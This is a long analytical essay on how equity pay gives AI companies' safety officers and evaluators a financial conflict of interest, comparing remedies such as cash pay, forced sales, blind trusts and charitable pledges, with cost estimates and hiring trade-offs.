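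Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely declared a much smaller proportion of plants to be within the limits. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, which matters because honest reports are only useful if someone acts on them.

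The new system paid auditors a flat fee from the central pool and a bonus for accuracy. But every plant in it also had an auditor it hadn't chosen, and every auditor knew that someone might check the readings. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from pay. A flat fee alone might have achieved much less if plants could still have replaced their auditors, because an honest auditor could still have lost future work.

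The experiment is more relevant to an AI company's outside reviewers than to its own safety officer, since the auditors didn't work for the plants. Even for outside reviewers, the comparison is imperfect, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them to plants at random, while there are only a few frontier AI developers and few organisations that can evaluate their models well.

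Inspectors could also remeasure a plant's pollution. No one can directly measure whether a model that a company held back would have caused a disaster, so it would be hard to pay a safety officer a bonus for accurate judgements. A company could still check some of the evidence behind those judgements. For example, a second team could repeat the tests of a model's hacking ability, and the company could reward evaluators whose results the second team reproduced. Deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable would still depend on judgement.

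AI companies could also copy the central pool. Several developers could pay into a fund that paid each company's safety officer a fixed salary, so that no officer's pay depended on one company's success. If each company still chose its own officer, the fund would remove less of the conflict than the pool did in Gujarat. The companies might also share an interest in lenient decisions, and the fund would have to resist pressure from all of them.

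### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules for AI include a looser version of the banks' principle. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In Measure 8.3, they promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to see that the people responsible for managing these risks take a reasoned and balanced approach.

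The measure lists several signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that the company gives staff who assess and reduce systemic risks suitable incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. This addresses the same issue as the bank rule, but the Code gives it only as an example of a healthy culture and doesn't tell companies how to pay anyone. "Incentives" could include bonuses and shares, but also promotions or praise from managers.

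A company that paid its safety officer mostly in stock could argue that it complied, because shares give the officer some reason to be cautious as well as a reason to approve models. The bank rule would at least require the company to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs.

Companies must also assign clear responsibility for managing risks, give the people in charge enough resources, and let staff challenge decisions, according to a summary of the chapter by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These provisions could help a safety officer however they are paid. An officer who owned no shares but had too few staff to run the tests would still have to rely on evidence from the teams that built the model.

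The EU's AI Office would have to decide whether a signatory's incentives were good enough. The chairs who led work on the Code wrote, in a statement in *AI Act Documents*, that the office's staff are exceptional but few, and constantly occupied by urgent deadlines. The staff are unlikely to examine pay as closely as bank supervisors do, but they could start by asking each signatory for just its safety officer's contract and checking whether the pay includes stock and who can change it.

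## Removing the interest through cash pay, forced sale or pledges

A company that kept stock out of its safety officer's contract would still have to decide what to pay instead, and what to do about any stock the officer already had. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed the simplest answer, that AI companies pay cash to the people who evaluate risk. He argued that nearly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm stood to lose huge sums of their own money by doing it.

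Few of the people who replied disputed that the conflict was real. One set out the costly-signal argument for equity but still concluded that, given how AI companies work, they should pay risk evaluators in cash. Another suspected that the companies couldn't afford it, and others answered that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. One reader wanted to go further and have no technical or policy employee hold equity, so that many more people would be looking for danger without a financial reason to play it down.

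### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after almost seven years to join Anthropic and help design the character of its Claude models. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity.

Carlsmith agreed that equity created a conflict, since it could bias his judgement without his noticing and give him a plain reason to prefer what was good for shareholders over what was good for the world. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of the money away, and he valued security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and being able to help his family. He planned to accept the equity for now, live so that he would be comfortable if it lost its value, and give it up later if his role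 or the situation changed.

Carlsmith's job doesn't involve threshold calls, but a safety officer could reason the same way. Living modestly would protect the officer from hardship, though someone who can afford to lose $5 million would usually still rather have it. The plan to reconsider later is a weaker safeguard, because the officer would still own the shares while deciding whether the stakes had become high enough to justify selling, and the bargaining experiments suggest that people misread the evidence in that position.

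Carlsmith also separated four questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Should frontier AI companies pay all their staff in cash, so that nobody holds equity?
2. Should they pay only safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay comparable with everyone else's?
3. If companies do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than other staff?
4. If companies change nothing, should other people press safety staff to refuse equity voluntarily?

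The first policy would remove the conflict for managers and colleagues as well as the officer, but it would be the most expensive and would not affect the equity they already own. The second is essentially Scholl's proposal. Carlsmith objected that the third would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs improving the models' abilities, especially to strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

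Informal pressure on safety officers to refuse equity would cut their pay just as sharply, because equity makes up so much of it, and would be least likely to work on the officers whom money influences most. A company that wants a disinterested safety officer therefore has to make the arrangement a condition of the job for whoever holds the post.

### What each remedy leaves behind

Suppose a newly appointed safety officer at Anthropic holds 50,000 vested shares and 50,000 unvested RSUs, together worth $8.3 million at the offer price of $83. The table shows how much a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the officer just after the company applied each remedy, ignoring tax and the lock-up.

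| Remedy | Equity it removes | Officer's loss from a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | $830,000 |
| Cash for future pay only | None of the existing holding | $830,000 |
| Blind trust, before the trustee sells anything | None | $830,000 |
| Sale of 20% of vested shares at one tender offer | 10,000 shares | $747,000 |
| Sale of all vested shares | 50,000 shares | $415,000 |
| Irrevocable gift of all vested shares | 50,000 shares | $415,000, and the charity loses as much if it keeps the shares |
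| Swap of all equity into an index fund with 2% in Anthropic | 100,000 shares and units | $16,600 |
| Swap of all equity into a fixed sum of cash | 100,000 shares and units | Nothing |

"Cash of equal value" can mean two things. An Anthropic recruit who received $1 million of RSUs in September 2025 held units worth about $5.9 million when the company listed. A company could pay a cash-only officer hired on the same day $1 million over four years, or raise the officer's pay as the share price rose. The second option would keep the officer's pay level with colleagues' but bring back the conflict, because the officer would still gain from a rising share price.

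The company can remove the interest only by fixing the sum in dollars on the day of the grant. The officer then misses any later gain, which is the main reason such a job would be hard to fill. As a compromise, the company could reset the officer's pay each year based on what other employers pay for similar work. Those employers also pay in equity, so a boom in AI shares would raise the officer's pay, but the officer's decisions would hardly affect it.

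**Index fund.** A company could also replace the officer's existing equity with units of equal value in a diversified fund. This works well if a halt affects only one company, but an alarming enough warning might frighten investors about the whole industry. If AI-dependent companies made up 30 per cent of the fund and fell by 5 per cent, the officer in the example would lose about $125,000. A fund without AI companies would avoid most of that loss.

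Scholl accepted that it is hard to avoid AI companies when so much of the stock market depends on them. He thought an employee's stake in their own company was a much more serious conflict, because employees have far more influence over its value than over any other company's. A swap is also harder to arrange before a company is listed. OpenAI, for example, would have to agree a price for shares that have no public market, and a generous price would be a favour to the officer. Using the price from the latest tender offer would leave less room for bargaining.

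**Compulsory sale at tender offers.** A private company could require its safety officer to sell as much as possible at every tender offer. Under a 20 per cent limit like the one in Anthropic's 2025 buyback, an officer who sold the maximum at each of three offers would still hold 51 per cent of the original stake.

A rising share price can also add more to the value of an officer's stake than sales remove. Someone who sold a fifth of their shares at $5.61 in the 2025 buyback still held shares worth twice what the whole holding had been worth at that price by September, when investors paid $14.10 a share. To remove the interest, the company would have to exempt the officer from its sale limits and buy all the shares at once. A compulsory sale does have an advantage over a voluntary one, since nobody can accuse the officer of selling because of an alarming test result.

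In a **blind trust**, an owner hands assets to an independent trustee, who may sell them and buy others without telling the owner. The officer still has a financial interest at first, because the officer knows what went into the trust. US ethics rules likewise treat the original assets as a federal official's own interest until the trustee reports having sold them.

A trust would help remove a safety officer's financial interest only if it required the trustee to sell the company's shares by a set date. A trust that the owner controls does not remove it. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has 1.5 million options in a trust that he controls, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

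One reply to Scholl suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely making the world much better. The officer would get nothing for a model that ended in disaster, but would still be rewarded for getting to a good outcome first.

Suppose the windfall would be $10 million. Releasing a borderline model gives the company a 30 per cent chance of eventually earning it and a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Halting avoids the disaster but cuts the chance of the windfall to 20 per cent. The officer's expected payout is $3 million from a release and $2 million from a halt, so the officer still has a financial reason to release. If the payout depended on the whole world's success, a halt at one company would cost the officer less, because another developer might still succeed. But somebody would have to judge when the world had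 improved enough, perhaps decades later.

Another reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then paying a huge prize. Others objected that only people with another income could take the job, and that an evaluator short of money would be easier to influence. Another problem is that the prize would most likely go to evaluators whose warnings the company had ignored, because if a company heeds a warning and holds a model back, nobody can prove that the model would have caused a disaster.

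### Unvested equity and the lock-up

Unvested equity is harder to deal with because the officer doesn't own it yet, so can't sell it or give it away. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

If Anthropic made the recruit with $1 million of RSUs from September 2025 its safety officer on the day it listed, about 50,200 of the recruit's units would not yet have vested. Even if the officer could sell every monthly instalment as soon as it arrived, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost them about $417,000 on the first day, $270,000 after one year and $123,000 after two. By then the officer might have made several threshold calls.

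The company could cancel the unvested units, which would punish the officer for taking the job. It could let them all vest immediately, so the officer could sell them but would lose much of the financial reason to stay. Or it could replace them with fixed cash on the same schedule, in this case 34 monthly payments of about $123,000. Fixed cash removes the officer's interest in the share price and keeps the incentive to stay. But an officer who resigned in protest would forfeit the remaining payments, unless the company promised to make them anyway.

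Any of these swaps could also attract an employee who has seen worrying test results and wants the safety post in order to turn stock into cash before investors learn of the results. The company could reduce that risk by fixing the conversion date well in advance, as a 10b5-1 plan does for ordinary sales.

An employee can give up unvested equity without the company's help by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff must stay for six months before any equity vests. He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes him a more credible critic, but he no longer has any part in the company's decisions.

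A listing makes vested shares easier to value, but at first it stops holders from selling most of them. An Anthropic officer who sold the permitted 10 per cent on the first day and another 35 per cent after the annual results would still have 55 per cent of the original holding. After that, Mint reports, most staff need a 10b5-1 plan, which they can set up only during a five-day window around the quarterly results. An officer who just missed a window could wait about three months for the next one, and then up to 60 more days for the first sale.

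Donating the shares would not remove the interest quickly either, because many employees must wait until spring 2027 to donate most of them, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

In the meantime, the company could take over the price risk by contract. It would pay the officer the difference if the share price fell below an agreed level and collect the difference if it rose above it. The officer would still own the shares but neither gain nor lose on them. Lock-up agreements often forbid such contracts as well as sales, so the company might need its underwriters' consent. Getting consent for one person should be much easier than getting thousands of staff released from the lock-up.

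### Pledged equity

Anthropic's staff have already pledged a great deal of their equity to charity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of them take part in the company's gift-matching programme. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could add about $53 billion.

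How much a pledge reduces the donor's own interest depends on how far the gift has gone:

1. After a non-binding promise, the donor can still keep the shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes the founders' pledges in these terms.
2. After a binding pledge, the donor can no longer keep the money, but the size of the eventual gift still depends on the share price.
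3. After an irrevocable transfer, the charity owns the shares and bears any loss.
4. After the charity sells the shares, neither the donor nor the charity has any stake in the price.

The first three stages leave a donor who cares about the charity with a motive to keep the share price high, and Anthropic's matching programme makes that motive stronger. It matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

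Suppose an early employee with $4 million of equity makes a binding pledge of half of it. The employee keeps $2 million, and the charities can expect $8 million. If the share price then falls by 5 per cent, the employee loses $100,000 instead of $200,000, but the charities lose $400,000. An employee who cares about the charities' money a quarter as much as their own therefore has as much reason to protect the share price as before the pledge.

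One Anthropic employee who had made a binding pledge of half their equity argued that they would have had 99 per cent as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if they held no shares, because colleagues would be giving far larger sums to much the same causes. The employee meant this as a defence of keeping equity, but if the argument is right, a safety officer who shares those colleagues' causes would not become disinterested by giving away every share.

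A donor who thought carefully about doing good would also count the people a disaster would harm, and might well accept a smaller gift to prevent one. But evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed is often ambiguous, and a person may find it easier to be optimistic when the money would save lives than when it would buy a bigger house. An officer who had given up all personal wealth for a cause might even feel less need to guard against bias.

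In the cleanest version, the officer would give the shares to a charity that sells them at once and invests the proceeds elsewhere. The officer would have no say over the sale. Unvested shares would need separate treatment because the matching plan covers only gifts of vested shares, according to Protos.

A donor can also give away shares and keep influence over the company. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose donors recommend grants. Ordinary staff also get some votes in return for pledges. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives employees Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. Class E shares carry votes on special matters and no claim on profits.

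Voting rights were once given as a reason to keep equity in Anthropic. In April 2024 Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who had just joined a policy think tank, whether he worried about the money his household would lose if AI development paused. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, answered that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had no plans to give up all her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, whether or not she owned equity.

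The argument that selling stock means giving up votes is weaker now. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98 per cent of their stock before losing a say in how that share is voted. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, had about 239 million shares after the listing. He could sell or give away all but 4.8 million and keep his say, but those 4.8 million would still be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

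### Gifts to the organisations that evaluate AI companies

Some of the pledged money may go to the non-profits that check the companies' safety claims. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). An outside evaluator with no Anthropic shares could depend on gifts that shrink when Anthropic's share price falls.

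Evaluators have different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". This does not expressly exclude other employees, but METR said it usually applies much tighter restrictions and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

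METR's independence became more important in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

A month earlier, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described a claim by the blogger Kevin Bass that Anthropic equity was indirectly funding METR. Protos said it had not checked the claim. Bass traced the money through Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and the foundations he supports. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz helped set up, says the shares did not go to that organisation.

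Moskovitz's reply deals with his own wealth, but the allegation was about where the money goes afterwards. An evaluator can fairly easily refuse a cheque from an Anthropic employee, but it is much harder to tell whether a grant contains money that the employee first gave to a donor-advised fund or a grant-maker. Staff have already begun giving on a large scale. Protos found that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August 2026, though that figure doesn't show which charities received them.

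Transformer's article was mostly about future donations, and the publication has a connection to the subject because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The article quoted a prediction that donors who work in the industry will be reluctant to fund groups that would hurt it, such as those campaigning for a pause. The essay *ea as a moloch nobody chose* similarly argues that Anthropic's staff will fund much the same organisations because they share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest. It also raises the objection that employees of drug companies often give to critics of the drug industry, and notes that government funding for AI safety is growing.

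If the prediction is right, evaluators whose views suit the donors would grow and harsher ones would struggle to hire, even if no donor asked for a lenient report. An evaluator could protect itself by refusing all gifts from staff of the companies it tests, including gifts through intermediaries, but it would then need another source of money. Donors could also pay into a common fund, like the central pool in Gujarat, that chose the evaluators without the donors' advice.

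### Who has to give up equity

When readers asked Scholl whom his proposal meant by risk evaluators, he said he wasn't sure who had the most influence, but he named company leaders and safety staff, including red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The number of people this covers varies widely with how strictly a company reads it. At Anthropic, a narrow rule would apply to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, while a wider one would add the specialists who draft the Risk Report.

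The argument for the wider rule is strong, because the experiments suggest that bias enters while people are interpreting evidence. An officer without shares could therefore pick up bias from a summary written by shareholders. A sensible version of the rule would cover everyone who makes the decision, formally recommends it, or writes the conclusions the officer relies on. It could leave out engineers who run tests that a second team can repeat, because that team could catch their mistakes.

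The chief executive is a harder case because no plausible salary would replace Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic. The company could instead limit his power, letting him stop a model by himself but not release one over the safety officer's objection. His shares would then matter less, since the decision he has a financial reason to prefer would always need the agreement of someone who holds no shares.

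People also move between teams. Some people who replied to Scholl expected a special pay arrangement to make staff more reluctant to take on the role or to leave it. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year at a time, so a member who gave up equity might be back in an ordinary research job a year later.

The member's interest in the share price depends on what the company promises for that next job. If it promises to restore the member's old shares, the member keeps that interest throughout the year. If it promises a new grant worth a fixed sum in dollars, a lower share price just means the member will receive more shares. A waiting period between leaving the group and receiving new equity would make it harder to arrange a reward in advance.

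Even with these measures, the officer's colleagues would still own shares. At Anthropic, a 10 per cent fall from the offer price would cost current and former staff about $14 billion on their options alone. The company can at least stop those colleagues from controlling what the officer sees and earns. Evaluators could send their results directly to the officer, without a product manager editing them first, and a board committee could set the officer's pay, as at banks.

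## What recruiting safety officers without equity would cost

A company that replaces its safety officer's stock with a fixed sum has to pay it in cash, and the officer gives up any later rise in the share price. The cash is a minor expense for a company as rich as Anthropic. The officer's missed gains can be enormous, which makes a good candidate more likely to refuse the job.

### What safety jobs pay now

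In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models. Fortune (2025) reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and Sam Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing also mentioned performance-related bonuses. A company that wanted a disinterested officer would have to ensure that such bonuses didn't depend on sales or release dates.

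Salaries for less senior safety staff are lower but still high. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) lists $310,000 to $460,000, and its *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) lists $293,000 to $405,000. Both posts came with equity, which OpenAI described only as "generous".

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). If the head of preparedness received only that average, the job would pay about $2.1 million a year, nearly three-quarters of it in stock. A researcher with a $385,000 salary and the same average award would receive about four-fifths of their pay in stock. A few very large awards to star researchers may have raised the average, so typical safety staff could receive less.

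Anthropic's accounts are harder to read because they leave out the cost of RSUs, which the company could not record until it listed. It recorded $2.2 billion of other stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, NDTV Profit reports, or about $415,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed by September. If staff earn the $23.7 billion of unrecorded RSU expense over about 2.1 years, it averages roughly $2.1 million per employee per year. So $2 million a year is a reasonable guess at the cash needed to replace an ordinary equity package at either company, though a senior officer would probably cost more.

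Government AI institutes and non-profit evaluators such as METR have no shares to offer, so their staff already do similar work without equity in their employer. An AI company could hire from them without compensating a recruit for stock they gave up, unless the recruit still held some from an earlier job.

### The cost to the company

Suppose Anthropic stopped granting equity to 50 people, enough to include the safety officer and the specialists who write the conclusions the officer relies on, and paid each an extra $2 million a year in cash. That would cost $100 million a year. According to thezvi, the company had $112.4 billion in cash on 30 June 2026, so a year of these payments would use less than 0.1 per cent of it. This table shows the annual cost for different numbers of people and different payments.

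| People paid in cash | $500,000 extra each | $2 million extra each | $10 million extra each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $2 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 50 | $25 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| 250 | $125 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 5,300 (all staff) | $2.65 billion | $10.6 billion | $53 billion |

Even paying 250 people $2 million each for a year would use about 0.4 per cent of the June cash. Paying the whole workforce this way would use more than 9 per cent, a noticeable expense.

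A company pays salaries every year, so its yearly spending is a better comparison than its savings. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $190 million a day, so the 50-person scheme would cost roughly half a day's spending each year.

The $100 million also overstates the cost, because Anthropic would keep the stock it would otherwise have given those 50 people. Its shareholders would have been better off if it had paid its September 2025 recruits in cash, since those recruits' RSUs had grown almost sixfold in value by the listing.

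A younger company would find the cash much harder to spare. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so $100 million would have been more than twice its 2023 revenue and over a quarter of its 2024 revenue. The company lost $2.98 billion on its operations in 2024, so the money would have had to come from investors, who were also paying for the computing power to train models. Granting stock used no cash.

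But a young company also needs fewer evaluators and competes with smaller offers. Paying one officer an extra $500,000 would have cost Anthropic 1.2 per cent of its 2023 revenue. It could probably have afforded one disinterested officer then, but not a whole department.

When Adam Scholl proposed cash pay in 2024, readers debated the cost. One estimated that mid-level engineers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. By that estimate, paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year, though Scholl had far fewer people in mind. Another reader replied that OpenAI, then reportedly losing $5 billion a year, could almost certainly raise that much.

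Buying out the equity that staff already own would cost much more than replacing future grants. At $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs come to nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, so buying out 50 people with average holdings would cost about $2.2 billion. Actual holdings differ greatly between early and recent staff, and the average doesn't subtract the small price that option holders must pay for their shares. Anthropic would get the equity back, so it would spend cash without necessarily losing value.

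The choice of officer affects the total cost far more than the salary does. Buying all of Jared Kaplan's shares at the offer price would cost nearly $20 billion, about 15 per cent of the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. Hiring an officer from outside the company would avoid that expense.

### The cost to the recruit

A recruit who takes cash instead of stock of equal value loses nothing at first, but misses any later rise in the stock's price. At the prices Protos lists, $1 million of Anthropic stock granted in March 2025 was worth $14.8 million at the offer price, and $1 million granted in May 2026 was worth $1.4 million. A recruit paid in cash would have had $1 million in either case, plus whatever they earned by investing it.

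The prospectus shows that Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025, which Financial Express says counted as $9.26 million of his pay for the year. They would be worth about $142.5 million at the offer price if all of them vested. An officer who had accepted $9.26 million in cash that month would have received equal pay by the usual accounting, but would have ended up with about a fifteenth as much money.

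Stock options are even harder to match with cash. In 2024 Anthropic gave Krishna Rao, its finance chief, options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each. If $1.30 was a fair estimate of the share price, those shares were worth $18.2 million. An option can't be worth more than the share it buys, so a fair cash substitute would have been at most $18.2 million. At the offer price, the options' paper gain would be more than $1.1 billion.

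These are among the largest gains in the history of employee pay, and a safety officer hired today without equity is unlikely to miss anything similar. Another fifteen-fold rise would take Anthropic's fully diluted value above $22 trillion. The stock can also fall. A $1 million grant converted into units at the listing-day opening price of $111.50 would have been worth about $744,000 at the following Tuesday's opening price.

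Whether cash and stock of the same value count as equal pay depends partly on how fast the recruit expects the company to grow. Most people would rather have a guaranteed $1 million than stock that they can't sell for a year and that might be worth $200,000 or $1.8 million. But people who join an AI company often expect faster growth than investors do, and Anthropic's staff were reluctant to sell even at the April 2026 tender offer.

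Suppose an optimistic recruit thinks the share price has a 30 per cent chance of tripling, a 40 per cent chance of staying the same and a 30 per cent chance of halving. Then $2 million of stock is worth $2.9 million to them on average (2 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5)), before any discount for risk. To hire 50 such people for cash, the company would have to pay each of them up to $900,000 on top of the $2 million, or up to $45 million a year extra in total. Anthropic could easily pay that, but the recruits would still envy their colleagues if the price tripled.

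Some recruits would also lose donation matching, because Anthropic's plan covers only gifts of vested shares. The company could fix this cheaply by matching cash gifts from its safety staff with a fixed sum that did not depend on the share price.

### Who would apply

Offering the ordinary salary without the stock would be the worst way to fill a cash-only post. A researcher choosing between a safety job at $555,000 a year and a job improving models at the same salary plus $1.5 million of stock a year would give up $6 million over four years by taking the safety job. The offer might still attract researchers who care only about safety, but not those who care only about money. Strong researchers who care about both would be the most likely to choose the other job, as Carlsmith warned.

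If the company offers cash equal to the value of the stock, the recruit gives up only the chance of a large gain. People who expect an accident or a government order to hurt the company would be the easiest to hire, since they think the stock is worth less than investors are paying for it. That expectation is reassuring in a safety officer, but such a person might also be too ready to stop a harmless model.

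Low pay would also favour people who are already rich. Altman, whose outside investments are worth billions, can easily do without equity in OpenAI. A former employee of a rival AI company might accept a small salary because they were living off shares in that rival. The hiring company would then have to ask the officer to sell those shares, and the officer might reasonably ask for compensation.

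Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* describes a researcher who gave up equity. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a large collection of text. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

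Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity was due to vest. The size of his grant isn't public, but if it had been $4 million vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have given him $500,000. Axios noted that other researchers who have resigned over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work and presumably kept their vested stock. They gave up their future grants, while Coxon also gave up pay he had nearly earned.

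Coxon's case is good evidence that some skilled researchers will give up a large sum over their concerns about AI, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that a company could fill a safety team with such people. Coxon was building models, had no say over threshold decisions as far as anyone has reported, and gave up the money to leave. Someone who thinks neither company is acting responsibly may not want to work for either on any terms.

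He also would not be disinterested if he changed his mind, because he still owns equity in OpenAI. A company that hired him as a safety officer would have to ask him to sell it, just as it would ask a recruit who had never criticised anyone to sell theirs.

Recruiting without equity is much harder for many posts than for one. A company filling one senior job can search for months for a qualified person who is content with cash, but a company filling 50 has to attract people with ordinary attitudes to money, and rivals can outbid it. Safety staff do move between rivals. In February 2026, OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, where he had worked on an AI safety team (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). If only one of two such companies stopped offering stock, its evaluators could move to the other and get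 stock there.

### Standing inside the company

Equity is so common at AI companies that a safety officer paid entirely in cash would stand out, with a smaller stake in the company than some administrative staff. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage its leaders' calendars and expense claims, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

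The wealth gap would be wide as well. Hill also estimates from a model, cited by VCCircle, that 598 employees, not counting founders, would each hold at least $100 million of equity after the listing. An officer earning $2.5 million a year in cash would need 40 years to earn $100 million before tax. But new employees with ordinary stock would be far poorer than these colleagues too. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, expects people who joined early in very junior jobs to do better than people who joined in very senior jobs just before the listing. Anthropic's staff must already be used to modestly senior people having huge fortunes, so they may not take wealth as a measure of rank.

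Annual pay is probably a better sign of how much a company values someone. OpenAI has given researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Calcalist. If the people who build the models receive such sums and the people who can stop them do not, staff will conclude that the company considers building models more important. Bank regulators had the same worry when they warned against underpaying risk managers.

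A company could reduce this problem by paying its safety officer as much in cash as its best-paid researchers receive in cash and equity combined, and by saying so publicly. Attaching the no-equity rule to the post would also help, so that nobody took it as a comment on the person in the job. Colleagues might even see the arrangement as a sign of trust, particularly if the chief executive publicly accepted the officer's decisions.

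High pay alone does not secure a post's standing. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) dates the disputed break-up of the company's preparedness team to the same month. Scandinaro had been in the $555,000 job for about five months.

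## How jobs, careers and reputation recreate the conflict

Suppose an AI company paid its safety officer $2.5 million a year in cash, had them sell all their shares, and checked their family's investments. The officer would lose no money if the share price fell. But the company would still set their pay, decide on promotions and be able to end the job, and the officer would still care what colleagues and future employers thought.

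### What an officer without shares can lose

Salary and promotion give the officer a reason to please whoever awards them. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who wants a second one-year term needs the company's leadership to renew it, and so has a reason not to object to releases too often. If a board committee made these decisions, members would want to please the committee, which might prefer more caution or less. Promotion is harder to fix because a company has few safety posts above the officer's own. An ambitious officer will probably look for a job in research or products, where the hiring managers may be people whose models the officer delayed.

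The threat of dismissal usually pushes an officer towards approving a release, because managers are more likely to resent a halt than an approval. After a public accident, it can push the officer towards caution instead, since the company may fire whoever missed the danger. An officer who fears both reactions may avoid a clear decision, for example by asking for another round of tests or writing a recommendation vague enough to fit any outcome.

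How the prospect of a next job affects a safety officer depends on which employer the officer hopes to join. Safety researchers move among a small number of employers. Three whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 described their careers in an open letter. Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A record of warnings may help an officer who hopes to join an outside evaluator or a government institute, but it may not help one who hopes to lead research at a rival developer, because the rival will wonder whether the officer would delay its models too.

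A safety officer's colleagues mostly want to see their work released, and most of them own shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that the few who didn't sign appeared to include four employees known for their concerns about safety, one of them Daniel Kokotajlo. By May 2024 all four had left. Their departures don't prove that colleagues drove anyone out, since OpenAI fired one of the four over an alleged leak and another had separately called for the board to resign.

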